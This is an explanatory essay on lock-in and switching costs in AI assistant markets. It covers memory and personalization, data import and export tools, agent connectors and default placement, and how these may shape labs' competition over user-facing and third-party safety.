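# Lock-In in AI Assistant Markets and Its Effect on Competition over Safety

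## What would it mean for an AI assistant to lock in its users?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational product built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. People use assistants to answer questions, draft documents and write code. Increasingly, they also use them to act on their behalf in other software, and assistants that do this are usually called agents. The companies that train the most capable models, known as AI labs, mostly sell their own assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Competitors include Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and the assistant from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. These products now store facts about their users, connect to their email and run inside company systems. Economists have long worried that customers may stay with products like these because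 leaving is difficult or expensive, rather than because the product is good. If that happens with assistants, it may also change how much care the labs take over safety, though economic theory does not settle whether they would take more care or less.

ChatGPT is the largest assistant, with 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026 on OpenAI's own count (Kahan 2026, *Google, Behind You*, ynet). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports 950 million users for Gemini in July 2026, but that count is monthly, so it includes people who open the product only once or twice a month. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou 2026), a survey of 1,999 American adult users in June 2026, is a better guide to what people rely on. It found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Copilot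 for 4%.

Most people use an assistant for free. Some pay a monthly subscription for stronger models or higher limits, and employers and schools buy plans for their staff and students. Labs also sell model access, priced by the amount of text processed, to developers who build it into products under their own names. Early in 2026, more than 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were paying subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. The share was far higher among the Americans in Zou's online survey, where 25% of ChatGPT's users had a personal paid plan and another 7% had one through work or school. Copilot's users were more likely to have a plan from an employer or school (20%) than to pay for their own (8%). How people get an assistant affects whether they can leave it. A free user can switch in an afternoon, but an office worker whose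 employer provides Copilot may have no say.

### What makes leaving costly

A switching cost is the money, time, data or quality a customer loses by moving from one provider to another. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) write in their survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that it arises when a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another. Customers are locked in when switching costs keep them with a provider they would not choose if they were starting fresh.

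With an assistant, the investment may be data, such as past conversations, uploaded files, and the notes the product keeps about the user's job, family or taste in prose. It may also be skill, since users learn how to phrase requests and where a given model tends to go wrong. It may be connectors, the links through which an assistant reads a calendar or a company database, each of which somebody has to set up and authorize again after a switch. A contract can add a financial cost, such as a year paid in advance. Emotional attachment is the least familiar of these costs in software, but it is not rare with assistants. Between 28% and 38% of the users in every age band of Zou's survey used an assistant for companionship. Farrell and Klemperer also count psychological costs, citing experiments in which people came to prefer a product because they had already chosen it.

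A user who has learned both Claude and ChatGPT can switch between them without relearning either, but transactional costs, such as closing one account and setting up another, recur with every switch. Zhang (2023), in *The Paradox of Data Portability and Lock-In Effects*, also distinguishes "market-inherent" switching costs, which come with the product, from "artificially raised" ones, which come from the seller's choices. Having to learn a new assistant is an example of the first, and a seller's decision not to provide an export button is an example of the second.

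Procrastination can keep users with a provider just as a switching cost can. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) models consumers who mean to change provider but keep putting it off. Once they have signed up, they put little downward pressure on the price they pay. Multi-homing, which means using or paying for more than one provider at the same time, makes switching easier. Four in five of the users Zou surveyed had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Someone who already works with two assistants can shift work between them without abandoning either, so her switching cost is lower than that of someone who has only signed up for a trial.

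### Staying is weak evidence of lock-in

A user who stays with ChatGPT for three years may simply think it is the best assistant. Retention, the share of customers still there after a stated period, cannot show lock-in by itself, because customers may stay out of habit, because of switching costs, or because they think the product is better. Farrell and Klemperer report a study of breakfast cereal that used households' purchases to estimate the average cost of switching brands. The estimate was $3.43, more than the price of any of the cereals. Changing cereals doesn't involve obstacles such as losing files, so the estimate must largely reflect taste and habit.

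A user is locked in if she stays with a provider she would not pick if she were starting today with nothing invested. Zou tried to measure this by asking users why they chose their platform. People who mainly use Claude gave the highest score for how well the product suited them (4.0 out of 5) and the lowest for habit (3.3), while those who mainly use Gemini gave the lowest for switching costs (2.9). People are not very good at telling their own habits from their preferences, and Zou leaves open which one dominates.

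A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as others join, as a telephone does. Zhang counts these among switching costs, but Farrell and Klemperer treat them separately, because a switching cost links one buyer's purchases over time, while a network effect links the purchases of different buyers. Their usage is clearer for assistants. A lawyer's assistant doesn't draft better because her neighbor uses the same one, at least not directly. It may benefit indirectly if developers build connectors for the most popular assistants first, or if a lab improves its model by learning from users' conversations. Zhang notes that economists dispute how strong such data loops are.

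Economies of scale also favor big firms, even when customers are not locked in. Training a frontier model costs about the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so a lab with more users has a lower training cost per user. That alone could leave a market with only two sellers, even if every user could switch between them quickly.

### The bargain and the rip-off

Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, describes how a firm in such a market must choose between a low price that captures customers and a high price that profits from those it already has. In the simplest model, firms charge the low price first and the high price later. Suppose two identical firms can each serve a customer for $100 a year, the customer will buy for two years, and changing firms costs her $40. In the second year her supplier can charge just under $140, because switching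 would cost her $40 on top of the rival's $100 price. Both firms anticipate this, so they compete for her in the first year until the price falls to $60. Over the two years she pays $200, the same as she would have paid with no switching cost.

Over a longer period, the exploitation looks milder per year. Farrell and Klemperer give a version in which new firms can enter freely and customers leave the market at a steady rate. If switching costs a customer $40, and a firm values a dollar from her next year at 90 cents after allowing for interest and the chance that she is gone, the firm charges her $36 below cost in the first year and $4 above cost in every later year, and breaks even overall.

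Farrell and Klemperer think lock-in seldom works out as neatly as in this arithmetic, where it harms nobody, and two of their reasons bear closely on assistants. The first-year price may have to fall below zero, and a firm that pays people to sign up attracts many who will never become paying customers. Assistants are already free to most users, so a lab that expects to profit from them later has to compete for them with something other than price, such as generous limits, advertising or possibly earlier releases, and some of that spending doesn't benefit users.

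The other reason is quality. Economic models of lock-in mostly deal with price, but Farrell and Klemperer point out that locked-in consumers "can equally be exploited with low qualities", and that a promise about future price helps little when nobody can write a contract about future quality. Safety is an extreme case, because a subscriber can see next year's price on an invoice but has no practical way to make a lab commit to how carefully it will test next year's model.

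It is not certain that switching costs weaken competition overall. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, judges that they raise profits in most theoretical models, but notes that there is little convincing empirical evidence. Later work found conditions under which they intensify competition instead. Dube, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, showed that adding switching costs to a model with no final period may lower prices, and Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, explained why.

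In Cabral's model, two sellers compete for a buyer year after year. With a small switching cost, the buyer's current seller raises its price a little and the rival cuts its own by about as much. Each is roughly as likely to make the next sale, so the two changes cancel out in the average price. Both sellers also lower their prices because having her as a customer is valuable the year after. With a large switching cost, she rarely switches, so she nearly always pays her current seller's higher price. Cabral concludes that switching costs generally amplify existing market conditions, making evenly matched markets more competitive and lopsided ones less so. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (Fabra and García, 2012) likewise concludes that switching costs should cause concern only in concentrated markets.

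One good natural experiment comes from toll-free 800 numbers in the United States. Until May 1993, a business could not change carriers without giving up its number. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that prices fell once customers could take their numbers with them, so the switching cost had been weakening competition in that market. Viard adds that switching costs are more likely to strengthen competition where new customers make up a larger share of the market.

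The market for AI assistants meets both conditions. It is lopsided, which points to softer competition, but it is also full of new users. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had added 200 million users in two months when it reached 1.2 billion. While growth is this fast, a lab has a great deal to gain by attracting new users, and if it charges new and existing subscribers the same price, the existing ones benefit too. The theory implies that this protection fades as growth slows.

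Smaller firms can still compete when users are locked in. A firm with many locked-in customers gains more from a high price than a firm with few, so it tends to charge more, which lets a smaller rival undercut it and sign up new users. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and in simple models it makes large market shares shrink. Strong economies of scale can reverse it.

### One user and $40

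Suppose a user knows of a rival to her current assistant that would be worth $5 a month more to her, counting price, quality and safety together. Switching has a one-time cost of $40, mostly the value of the evenings she would spend exporting files and explaining herself again, so she would need to use the rival for eight months to break even. If she expects to use it for 12 months, the benefit is $60 and she switches. If she expects to use it for only 6 months, the benefit is $30, so she stays with her current assistant even though the rival would suit her better in each of those months.

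The same $40 also gives the incumbent slack. Spread over 12 months, it comes to about $3.33 a month, and the incumbent can be worse than the rival by up to that amount, in price, quality or safety, without losing her. Over 6 months the figure is $6.67. The relevant period is how long she expects the rival's advantage to last. Where labs release new models every few months, she may reasonably doubt that today's better assistant will stay better for long, so rapid progress can keep users from switching.

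In an experiment in Zou's survey, users chose between hypothetical plans. They valued keeping their conversations out of model training at $2.97 a month, and keeping human reviewers from reading them at $11.20. A $40 switching cost spread over 12 months is $3.33 a month. All else being equal, an incumbent could therefore train on the average user's conversations without losing her, but she would leave if she knew that its staff were reading them. These estimates are rough, and they measure stated preferences, which people often act on less than they say they will.

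### Harm to the user and harm to everyone else

The $5 in the example reflects only what the user herself cares about, which includes some kinds of safety. User-facing safety protects the customer from harms such as leaked data, bad medical advice, or an agent that deletes the wrong folder. Third-party safety protects people outside the sale from harms such as a cyberattack that a criminal carries out with a model's help, or the loss of human control over an AI system. If a lab drops a safeguard against cyberattacks, the assistant is worth just as much to this user as before, and may be worth slightly more if the safeguard had blocked some of her harmless requests.

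So the $3.33 limit applies only to user-facing safety. For third-party safety, her self-interest sets no limit, even if moving were free. A limit may still come from law, lawsuits, a lab's own staff, or customers who care about strangers or expect a scandal to reach them. The two kinds of safety also overlap, since a hijacked agent can both leak its owner's data and attack other people. But an argument that holds for one kind may fail for the other, and people who make claims about "competition and AI safety" often do not specify which kind they mean.

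There are two opposed hypotheses about how lock-in affects the labs' conduct. One is that market concentration relieves the pressure to rush, because a lab whose customers will not leave over a three-month delay can spend those three months testing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, shows that this pressure exists. By that account, Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models unilaterally, and tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

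The other argument is that concentration removes customers' power to punish a lab. A lab that leaks data or ships a careless agent should lose business, but it loses less if its users have no good alternative or can't easily switch. Both arguments could be right, because the first concerns how much time labs have, while the second concerns the threat of users leaving, which mainly encourages labs to work on user-facing safety. A lab with captive users might test its models for months against misuse by hackers and still neglect its customers' privacy.

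## How strongly do memory and personalization hold a user?

Memory can make switching assistants harder, because a user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude has to explain again whatever she can't transfer about her job, her diet or her half-finished novel. Switching would get harder every month if her assistant kept improving as it learned more about her, but the studies so far point to a weaker effect. Memory improves some answers and makes others worse, most of its benefit comes early, and users can now take much of it with them.

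### How an assistant remembers

An AI assistant's memory is a system that saves text about the user and later adds some of it to the model's context, the text that the software supplies along with the user's question. The model needs this system to remember a user because chatting doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output.

OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists five possible sources for that text: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Custom instructions are directions that the user writes. Saved memories are single facts, such as that the user is going to Singapore in July. When the memory system launched in April 2024, it had only saved memories, and they went out of date because nothing removed the fact about Singapore after the trip was over.

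In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new version, says the process also revises old entries, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore" in time. Users can read and correct a summary of its notes, though OpenAI warns that the summary omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on. ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when doing so is likely to improve the response. Users can also restrict memory to one project, so that its chats refer only to each other.

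According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory consists of separate entries that users can view and edit by topic. Chats share this memory with Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out tasks. The memory leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and beliefs unless the user turns them on. Paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes.

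Searches like this usually work by retrieval. The software cuts old transcripts into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the new question into numbers the same way, finds the chunks whose numbers are closest, and pastes their text into the context (Goyal and Ray, 2026, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*).

Gemini also lets a user type in facts for it to keep, and a feature called Personal Intelligence adds past chats and data from Google's own apps when, in Google's words, they "could be helpful in formulating an answer". So in all three products, most of what a departing user would lose is text, which is easy to copy.

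### The argument that memory compounds

The argument for strong lock-in is that the more someone uses an assistant, the more it stores about her, which improves its answers and leads her to use it more. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and argues that an assistant's value grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory, much as a telephone network's value grows with its number of subscribers. Brcic describes a personal preference for the assistant with the longest shared history, but provides no measurements and leaves both the value curve and the switching costs for future work.

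Dorri and Zwick (2025) similarly argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that the company that owns an assistant has power over users because it can keep and recombine years of conversations they have mostly forgotten. They expect this imbalance to make users more dependent. Their paper is also theoretical and doesn't test its propositions.

Whether memory locks people in depends more on how its value grows with use than on whether it helps at all. Suppose memory makes an assistant worth $2 a month more after one month of use, $4 after two and $6 from the third month on. A user who switches gets $6 less value in her first month with the new assistant, $4 less in the second and $2 less in the third. Switching costs her $12 in total, whether she used the old assistant for six months or six years.

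Now suppose the benefit rises by $2 every month and never levels off. After a year, her old assistant's memory is worth $24 a month. A new assistant would improve at the same pace as the old one, so it would stay $24 a month behind for as long as she used it. The gap would widen on Brcic's curve. The compounding argument therefore holds only if the gains continue for a long time.

### Does memory improve the answers?

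Memory obviously improves the answers to some questions. *Know It, Act on It*, a 2026 study of how models use what they remember, put 1,000 questions about users' preferences to four models without showing them any earlier conversation. Every model got less than 3% right, because it had no way to know what the users liked. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy so that her underwater flash sets its own brightness. Without memory, ChatGPT gives her a general checklist and leaves her to work out what fits, whereas with memory it names a part that matches her camera and housing.

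*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to a fair test of how often this happens than an example chosen by the seller, because its 87 participants judged answers based on their own queries and memories. Each participant ran a prompt in ChatGPT that wrote out a profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. One of three models answered each query twice, once with nine relevant memory entries in its context and once with none, and the participant chose between the two answers.

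| Model and instructions | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 only | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 only | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| All models, use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
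| All models, use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory made the answer worse about as often as it made it better, and pushing the models to personalize more lowered their scores. The researchers picked the queries where memory changed the answer most, so the table does not describe ordinary use, in which memory often makes no difference. The judgments are also noisy. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favored the same answer 68% of the time.

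On the pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while a GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67% of the time and a specialized scoring model 81%. A lab that relies on automated graders like these will probably overrate its own memory feature. *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026) reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems in OpenAI's internal testing. That is a real improvement, but recall tests don't measure whether an assistant brings up correctly remembered facts where the user doesn't want them.

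The largest experiment on how memory affects users over time comes from Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each person was randomly assigned a model with no memory, a model with summaries of the earlier sessions, or a model with a profile from a long questionnaire. People whose model had a memory rated it as more personalized than the group without did, by 0.67 standard deviations, but they did not find it more useful, more competent or closer to them.

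All three groups rated the model more useful and felt closer to it as the days went by, including the people whose model kept no memory from one day to the next. This suggests that familiarity causes part of the lock-in that seems to come from memory. But the experiment was short, and four earlier sessions gave the model little to remember. Sensible general answers may also work well for relationship advice, whereas somebody returning to a long coding project would probably miss the model's notes more.

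### How soon do the gains level off?

Research on personalization mostly finds that the first few items from a user's history improve results quickly and later ones add little. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) tested how well a model could write in a particular user's style. Adding a single past item improved results sharply, and further items helped less and less. *PersonaFactor* (2026), which tailored answers to questions, found fast improvement over the first few items and little after that. *MoF* (2026) got its best results on one task with around 128 recent interactions.

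Too much history can even make a model's answers worse, because the model has to find the relevant part. *LUCid* (2026) measured this with questions whose answers depended on something the user had revealed in an earlier conversation. The model, Qwen 3.5, got 74% right when its context held only the relevant history and 60% when a few unrelated sessions were added. With 200 sessions it got 47.5%, barely better than the 46% it got with no history. Better software can prevent this decline. In *ProTTT* (2026), results got worse as the researchers pasted in more history, from 30 items to 100. When they trained a small memory component on the history instead, results held steady up to 300 items, though the extra items brought little benefit.

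Some tasks do benefit from a long record of the user. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a system that used each person's full history outperformed versions limited to 10 to 50 selected records. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), a model's imitation of one person's messages kept improving until it drew on about eight years of them. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which predicted people's trading decisions, one method gained much of the benefit from a modest amount of history, while another kept improving with more. An assistant that ghostwrites someone's letters might therefore be hard to replace, but most people want simpler help, such as a suggestion for a dinner without meat.

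Nobody seems to have measured how long a new assistant takes to catch up with an old one. If a chat counts for about as much as one of the interactions in *MoF*, a person who starts five chats a day would reach 128 interactions in under four weeks. The comparison is loose because those interactions were not chats with an assistant, but catching up probably takes closer to weeks than to years. *MoF* also used public datasets and mostly small models, and a stronger model might benefit more from a long history.

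### Feeling known

People who believe that an assistant is getting to know them may hesitate to leave it, even when its answers have not improved. *PAIR* (2026) tested a companion program that interprets its users' emotions. Participants rated it 5.37 out of 7 for learning about them over time, but its errors in judging how good or bad they felt did not fall significantly over the same days.

Twelve of the same participants also said the companion forgot things, and nine described corrections that didn't last. One had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day. A user with that experience has less to lose by switching to another companion.

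There is some evidence that people share more personal details with a model that remembers them. Akbulut and colleagues counted these details in each conversation and found that the number rose from day to day in every group. It rose slightly faster for people whose model had memory, but they had not planned to test this difference. This gives modest support to the first part of the loop, in which use leads to more stored information. There is less evidence for the rest of the loop, in which stored information makes people use the assistant more.

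Surveys of what people do provide evidence against a strong hold from memory and personalization. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed AI users in late 2025 and found that 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Their conclusion that switching costs are negligible is too strong, because they recruited mostly through technology forums, and someone who tries Gemini on the side may still keep her long projects in ChatGPT. Zou's broader survey suggests that this happens, since far more people had tried a second assistant than relied on one for particular tasks.

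### Moving a memory to another assistant

In March 2026 both Anthropic and Google launched tools for importing memory from a rival assistant. With Anthropic's tool, the user copies a prompt from Claude's settings into her old assistant, which then writes out what it has stored about her. The prompt, shown in *Import and export your memory from Claude*, covers her instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects and goals, the tools she uses, and corrections she has made. It calls for her own words where possible rather than summaries, and ends with a question about whether the list is complete. She pastes the reply into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries that she can check.

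Google has a similar prompt, and also accepts whole chat archives. A user downloads her history from ChatGPT or Claude as a .zip file and uploads it to Gemini, where she can search the old chats and continue them. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives limits of 5 GB per file and five files a day, and an import can take up to a day. The tool does not work with school or employer accounts, for anyone under 18, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, although EU law gives people a right to take their data elsewhere. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including to train AI models. People in Zou's survey put a price on avoiding this kind of use, so for some of them it is a drawback of importing.

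Stated facts transfer well between assistants, and a rival's model can use them immediately. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ChatGPT write their profiles, using a prompt much like those in the import tools. The profiles improved Claude's answers about as much as they improved those of OpenAI's own model.

Inferred preferences are less certain to transfer. ChatGPT may have a written note that a user likes short answers, but if it infers this from her old chats each time, there may be no note for the prompt to retrieve. She cannot check that the list is complete, because ChatGPT's assurance that it is would also be generated text and could be wrong. Anthropic calls its import experimental and says that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

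Goyal and Ray tested how well memories work after a change of model. They had two small open models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, write notes on 48 invented histories, and then had each model answer questions from the other's notes. Compared with using its own notes, Llama's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with Qwen's notes, while Qwen's fell by 13 with Llama's. This is probably because Qwen took better notes. In an early check, its notes kept 86% of the facts needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 65%.

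They also tried to repair the inherited notes until the new model did at least 90% as well as it would with notes of its own. Rewriting the notes without the original history never reached that target, but rewriting them with the history reached it in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. This favors Google's archive upload over a pasted list, because a new assistant can go back to an old chat for something the list left out. The test involved only one pair of models, both much smaller than those in commercial assistants.

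A user who stays with her provider can also lose memories when it changes its system. After Anthropic moved its users to a new version of memory in 2026, it let people who thought something was missing from Claude's memory export their old memory until September 9. A measure of what a user loses by switching should therefore count only what she would have kept by staying.

Project structure mostly does not transfer when a user switches assistants. Anthropic's prompt collects the names and goals of projects, and Google's upload brings over the chats, but neither company describes a way to rebuild a project with its files, instructions and separate memory. A user can rebuild one or two projects by hand in an evening, but may not bother with thirty.

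A user who switches assistants cannot take the old one's manner of talking with her, though she can ask the new one to be brief or to joke more. Some people are attached to that manner, as the protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o showed. Memory may add to this attachment. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which access to past chats made people more likely to see an assistant as a friend than as a tool, but did not make the assistant more enjoyable.

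### Who gains from import and export

A challenger can use import tools as cheap advertising. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* interprets Google's launch as an attempt to weaken the habits of ChatGPT's users, who were more numerous and came back more often.

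In the earlier example of a $40 switching cost, the user stayed if she expected the rival's $5-a-month advantage to last only six months. If an import tool saves her $15 worth of explaining, the cost falls to $25 and she breaks even after five months, so she switches. The tool also reduces how much worse than its rival her current provider can be over six months without losing her, from $6.67 a month to $4.17.

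An incumbent keeps that slack if it makes export difficult, which is a case of what Zhang calls an artificially raised switching cost. It could remove the export button, send the archive in a format that rivals can't read, or omit inferred preferences. The Data Transfer Initiative, which builds tools for moving personal data between services, raised this problem in *The future of generative AI is personal* (2023). It imagined an artist who spends months tuning an image generator to her taste, and asked whether she could download her settings and whether another service could interpret them.

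OpenAI allows both routes. ChatGPT has an export button, and OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. Blocking the copy-and-paste route would be awkward, because ChatGPT would have to refuse to tell users what it has stored about them. It could also put off new users, who have less reason to confide in an assistant if they expect to lose that information when they leave.

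## Do connected apps, agents and default placement tie users to one provider?

A user needs only an afternoon to replace an assistant that just answers questions, because most of what she would leave behind is text. An agent that sends her email and orders her groceries is harder to replace, because she has also given it account access, spending limits and routines. But setting these up again takes hours rather than weeks, and other software can do part of the work. Companies that own the email service, phone or browser in which an assistant works create stronger ties.

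### Moving an agent that handles email, calendar and shopping

A user who has had the same agent for a year might have it sort her email and draft replies at seven every morning, propose meeting times during the day, and order groceries on Sundays. To switch to a rival, she would have to rebuild the following.

| What she has built up | In this example | What moving it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Links to her email, her calendar and one grocery shop | Choosing each service in the new assistant and signing in |
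| Permissions | The agent may draft any reply, send only to colleagues, and spend up to $80 without asking | Setting each limit again, if the new assistant offers the same ones |
| Stored credentials | Logins in the agent's browser for two shops that have no connector | Signing in again, often with a code from her phone |
| Scheduled tasks | The morning sort and the Sunday order | Copying the wording and times, then turning off the old tasks |
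| Skills | Written instructions for turning receipts into an expense sheet | Copying the files and testing them with the new model |
| Payment details | A card and a delivery address | Entering them again |
| Record of past tasks | Brands she sent back, meetings she always declines | Exporting what the old assistant can list, and correcting mistakes as they come up |

When a user switches to a new agent, her emails and appointments stay with Google or whoever else runs the accounts, and the new agent connects to the same accounts.

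If the setup takes three hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her $60, more than the $40 that the whole move cost the user in the earlier example. She also has to learn how far she can trust the new agent. She probably read the old one's drafts for a few weeks before letting it send email, and it would be sensible to do the same again. Reading drafts for five minutes a day over 24 days takes another two hours, or $40. The total is $100, and a rival worth $5 a month more to her would need 20 months to make up for it.

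Careless users skip checking a new agent and give it full access on the first day. Checking therefore adds most to the switching costs of the people who care most about user-facing safety, whom a lab might expect to leave first after a bad incident.

Running both agents for a while would help her compare them, but they might both accept the same meeting or order the same groceries. She also has to remember to remove the old agent's access in her email account, because canceling the subscription may not end it.

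### What the Model Context Protocol makes portable

Connectors are among the easier things to replace, largely because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for how assistants and other software exchange messages. Anthropic released it as an open standard in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025. Connecting five assistants to 100 services without a standard takes 500 separate connectors. A shared standard reduces that to 105 programs, one server for each service and one client for each assistant.

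When a user connects her calendar, the assistant's software requests a list of tools from the calendar's server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. A tool for creating events, for example, might need a title, a date and a length. The software adds these descriptions to the model's context. If the user then asks to schedule lunch with her sister on Friday, the model writes a request for that tool, the software sends it, and the server creates the event and returns the result.

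A rival assistant can use the same server without anyone rewriting it, but a user who switches has to authorize every connection again. When she signs in to the calendar service, it issues a token, a string of characters that works like a key, to that one assistant. Limiting the token to one assistant is good security, because a token that several companies could pass around would be easier to steal.

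MCP lets a new assistant create events in a user's calendar, but it doesn't transfer the rest of what she has built up with her old one, such as her rule against meetings before ten. Her spending limits, schedules and record of past tasks also stay with the old provider. Skills are easier to move, because a skill is usually a folder of written instructions, sometimes with a small program, and Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. But she may have adjusted the instructions over months to suit one model, and another may follow them differently.

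MCP also doesn't require a service to admit every assistant, but most outside companies have little reason to refuse. *Gemini is about to work with a lot more of your favorite apps* (Sood, 2026) lists Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Zocdoc and Pandora among the services Google was adding to Gemini in August. A restaurant booking site benefits from bookings made through any assistant. A company that runs both a popular service and its own assistant has more reason to reserve the best access for that assistant.

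### When the provider already has the data

Google can spare its existing customers most of this setup. Personal Intelligence, which it launched in January 2026, links Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search in a single tap. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app, describes using it at a tire shop. Gemini suggested tires for the family minivan, partly based on road trip photos, then found the license plate number in another photo and the van's trim in Gmail. The feature is off by default. Woodward calls it a "key differentiator" that Google already holds the data, so users don't have to send it anywhere new.

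Google has since extended the links to contacts and Google Wallet, including payment methods and information about linked financial accounts, according to its *About personalization with Connected Apps*. For the user in the example, the links would cover her email, calendar and card. Rivals can match part of this, since ChatGPT and Claude can also connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. They would have more trouble matching what Google infers from her photos. Depending on her settings, Google associates her face with places and times to work out her interests and relationships.

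Gemini's access to Gmail and Photos gives people who use those services a reason to choose it, but this is not quite lock-in to Gemini. A Gmail user who had never opened Gemini would have the same reason to choose it today, so a current user is not staying with an assistant she would otherwise reject. Her investment is in Gmail and Photos, where she may have fifteen years of messages and pictures. She keeps these if she leaves Gemini, but her next assistant has less information to work with.

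The difference matters because an information gap, unlike a switching cost, does not fade with time. A one-time cost of $40 comes to about $1.11 a month over three years. If Google's extra access makes Gemini worth $3 a month more to her, she loses that $3 every month she uses another assistant, or $108 over the same three years. A rival has to be better by that much permanently, obtain the same access, or persuade her to move her email and photos too.

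A provider in this position can ask for data in return, as Google does. According to its help page, Google trains its models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from a user's emails and files while answering her, though not directly on her inbox. The summary of a short email "may just be the email". Users can turn this training off. Leaving completely takes more than disconnecting Gmail, because that does not delete what Gemini has already put in its chats. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget a piece of information to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentions that information.

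Google charges little for any of this. It first offered Personal Intelligence to paying subscribers in the United States, then opened parts of it to free users there. Free users got images based on their own photos in June (Bonggolto, 2026, *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall*) and a daily digest of their tasks and emails in September (Gangwar, 2026, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*). This resembles the low early prices in Klemperer's model. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) describes Google's approach as an "ecosystem" strategy that earns almost no direct revenue and will be harder to justify when growth slows.

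Personal Intelligence can also draw wrong conclusions about users. Woodward warns that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of a father at a golf course that he loves golf, when he is there because of his son.

### The assistant behind the button

A default assistant is the one that opens when a user presses the button on the side of a phone, says a wake word or clicks an icon in a browser. Srinivasan points out on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that such a button gives the user one service before they can compare it with any other. Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows and Office. Google puts Gemini in its Chrome browser and extended this to more countries in June (Diaz, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is on the way*).

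On iPhones the default is Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, released on September 14, 2026. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) says that it can search across messages, emails and photos and carry out actions in other apps. When a reviewer for Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* typed in the name of a television series, Siri AI found the episode they had last been watching on a streaming app. The review notes that Claude and ChatGPT can't search a phone like this because Apple builds Siri AI into the device. Indexing everything on the phone can take several days but requires no work from the user.

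Google supplies much of the technology behind Siri. In January, Apple and Google announced a multiyear deal under which Apple bases its own models on Gemini (Google, 2026). Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) reports that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Users still deal with Siri, so if Apple later replaced Google with another lab, they would not have to reconnect any apps and might not notice the change. This kind of default ties users to Apple and gives Google income without tying them to Google.

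Google also began paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall its Gemini assistant on phones, according to testimony in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search. Srinivasan explains that the court's 2025 ruling in that case bars Google from making exclusive default deals for the Gemini app, Search or Chrome. Phone makers can therefore offer a competing assistant alongside Gemini, though most users may never change which assistant the button opens.

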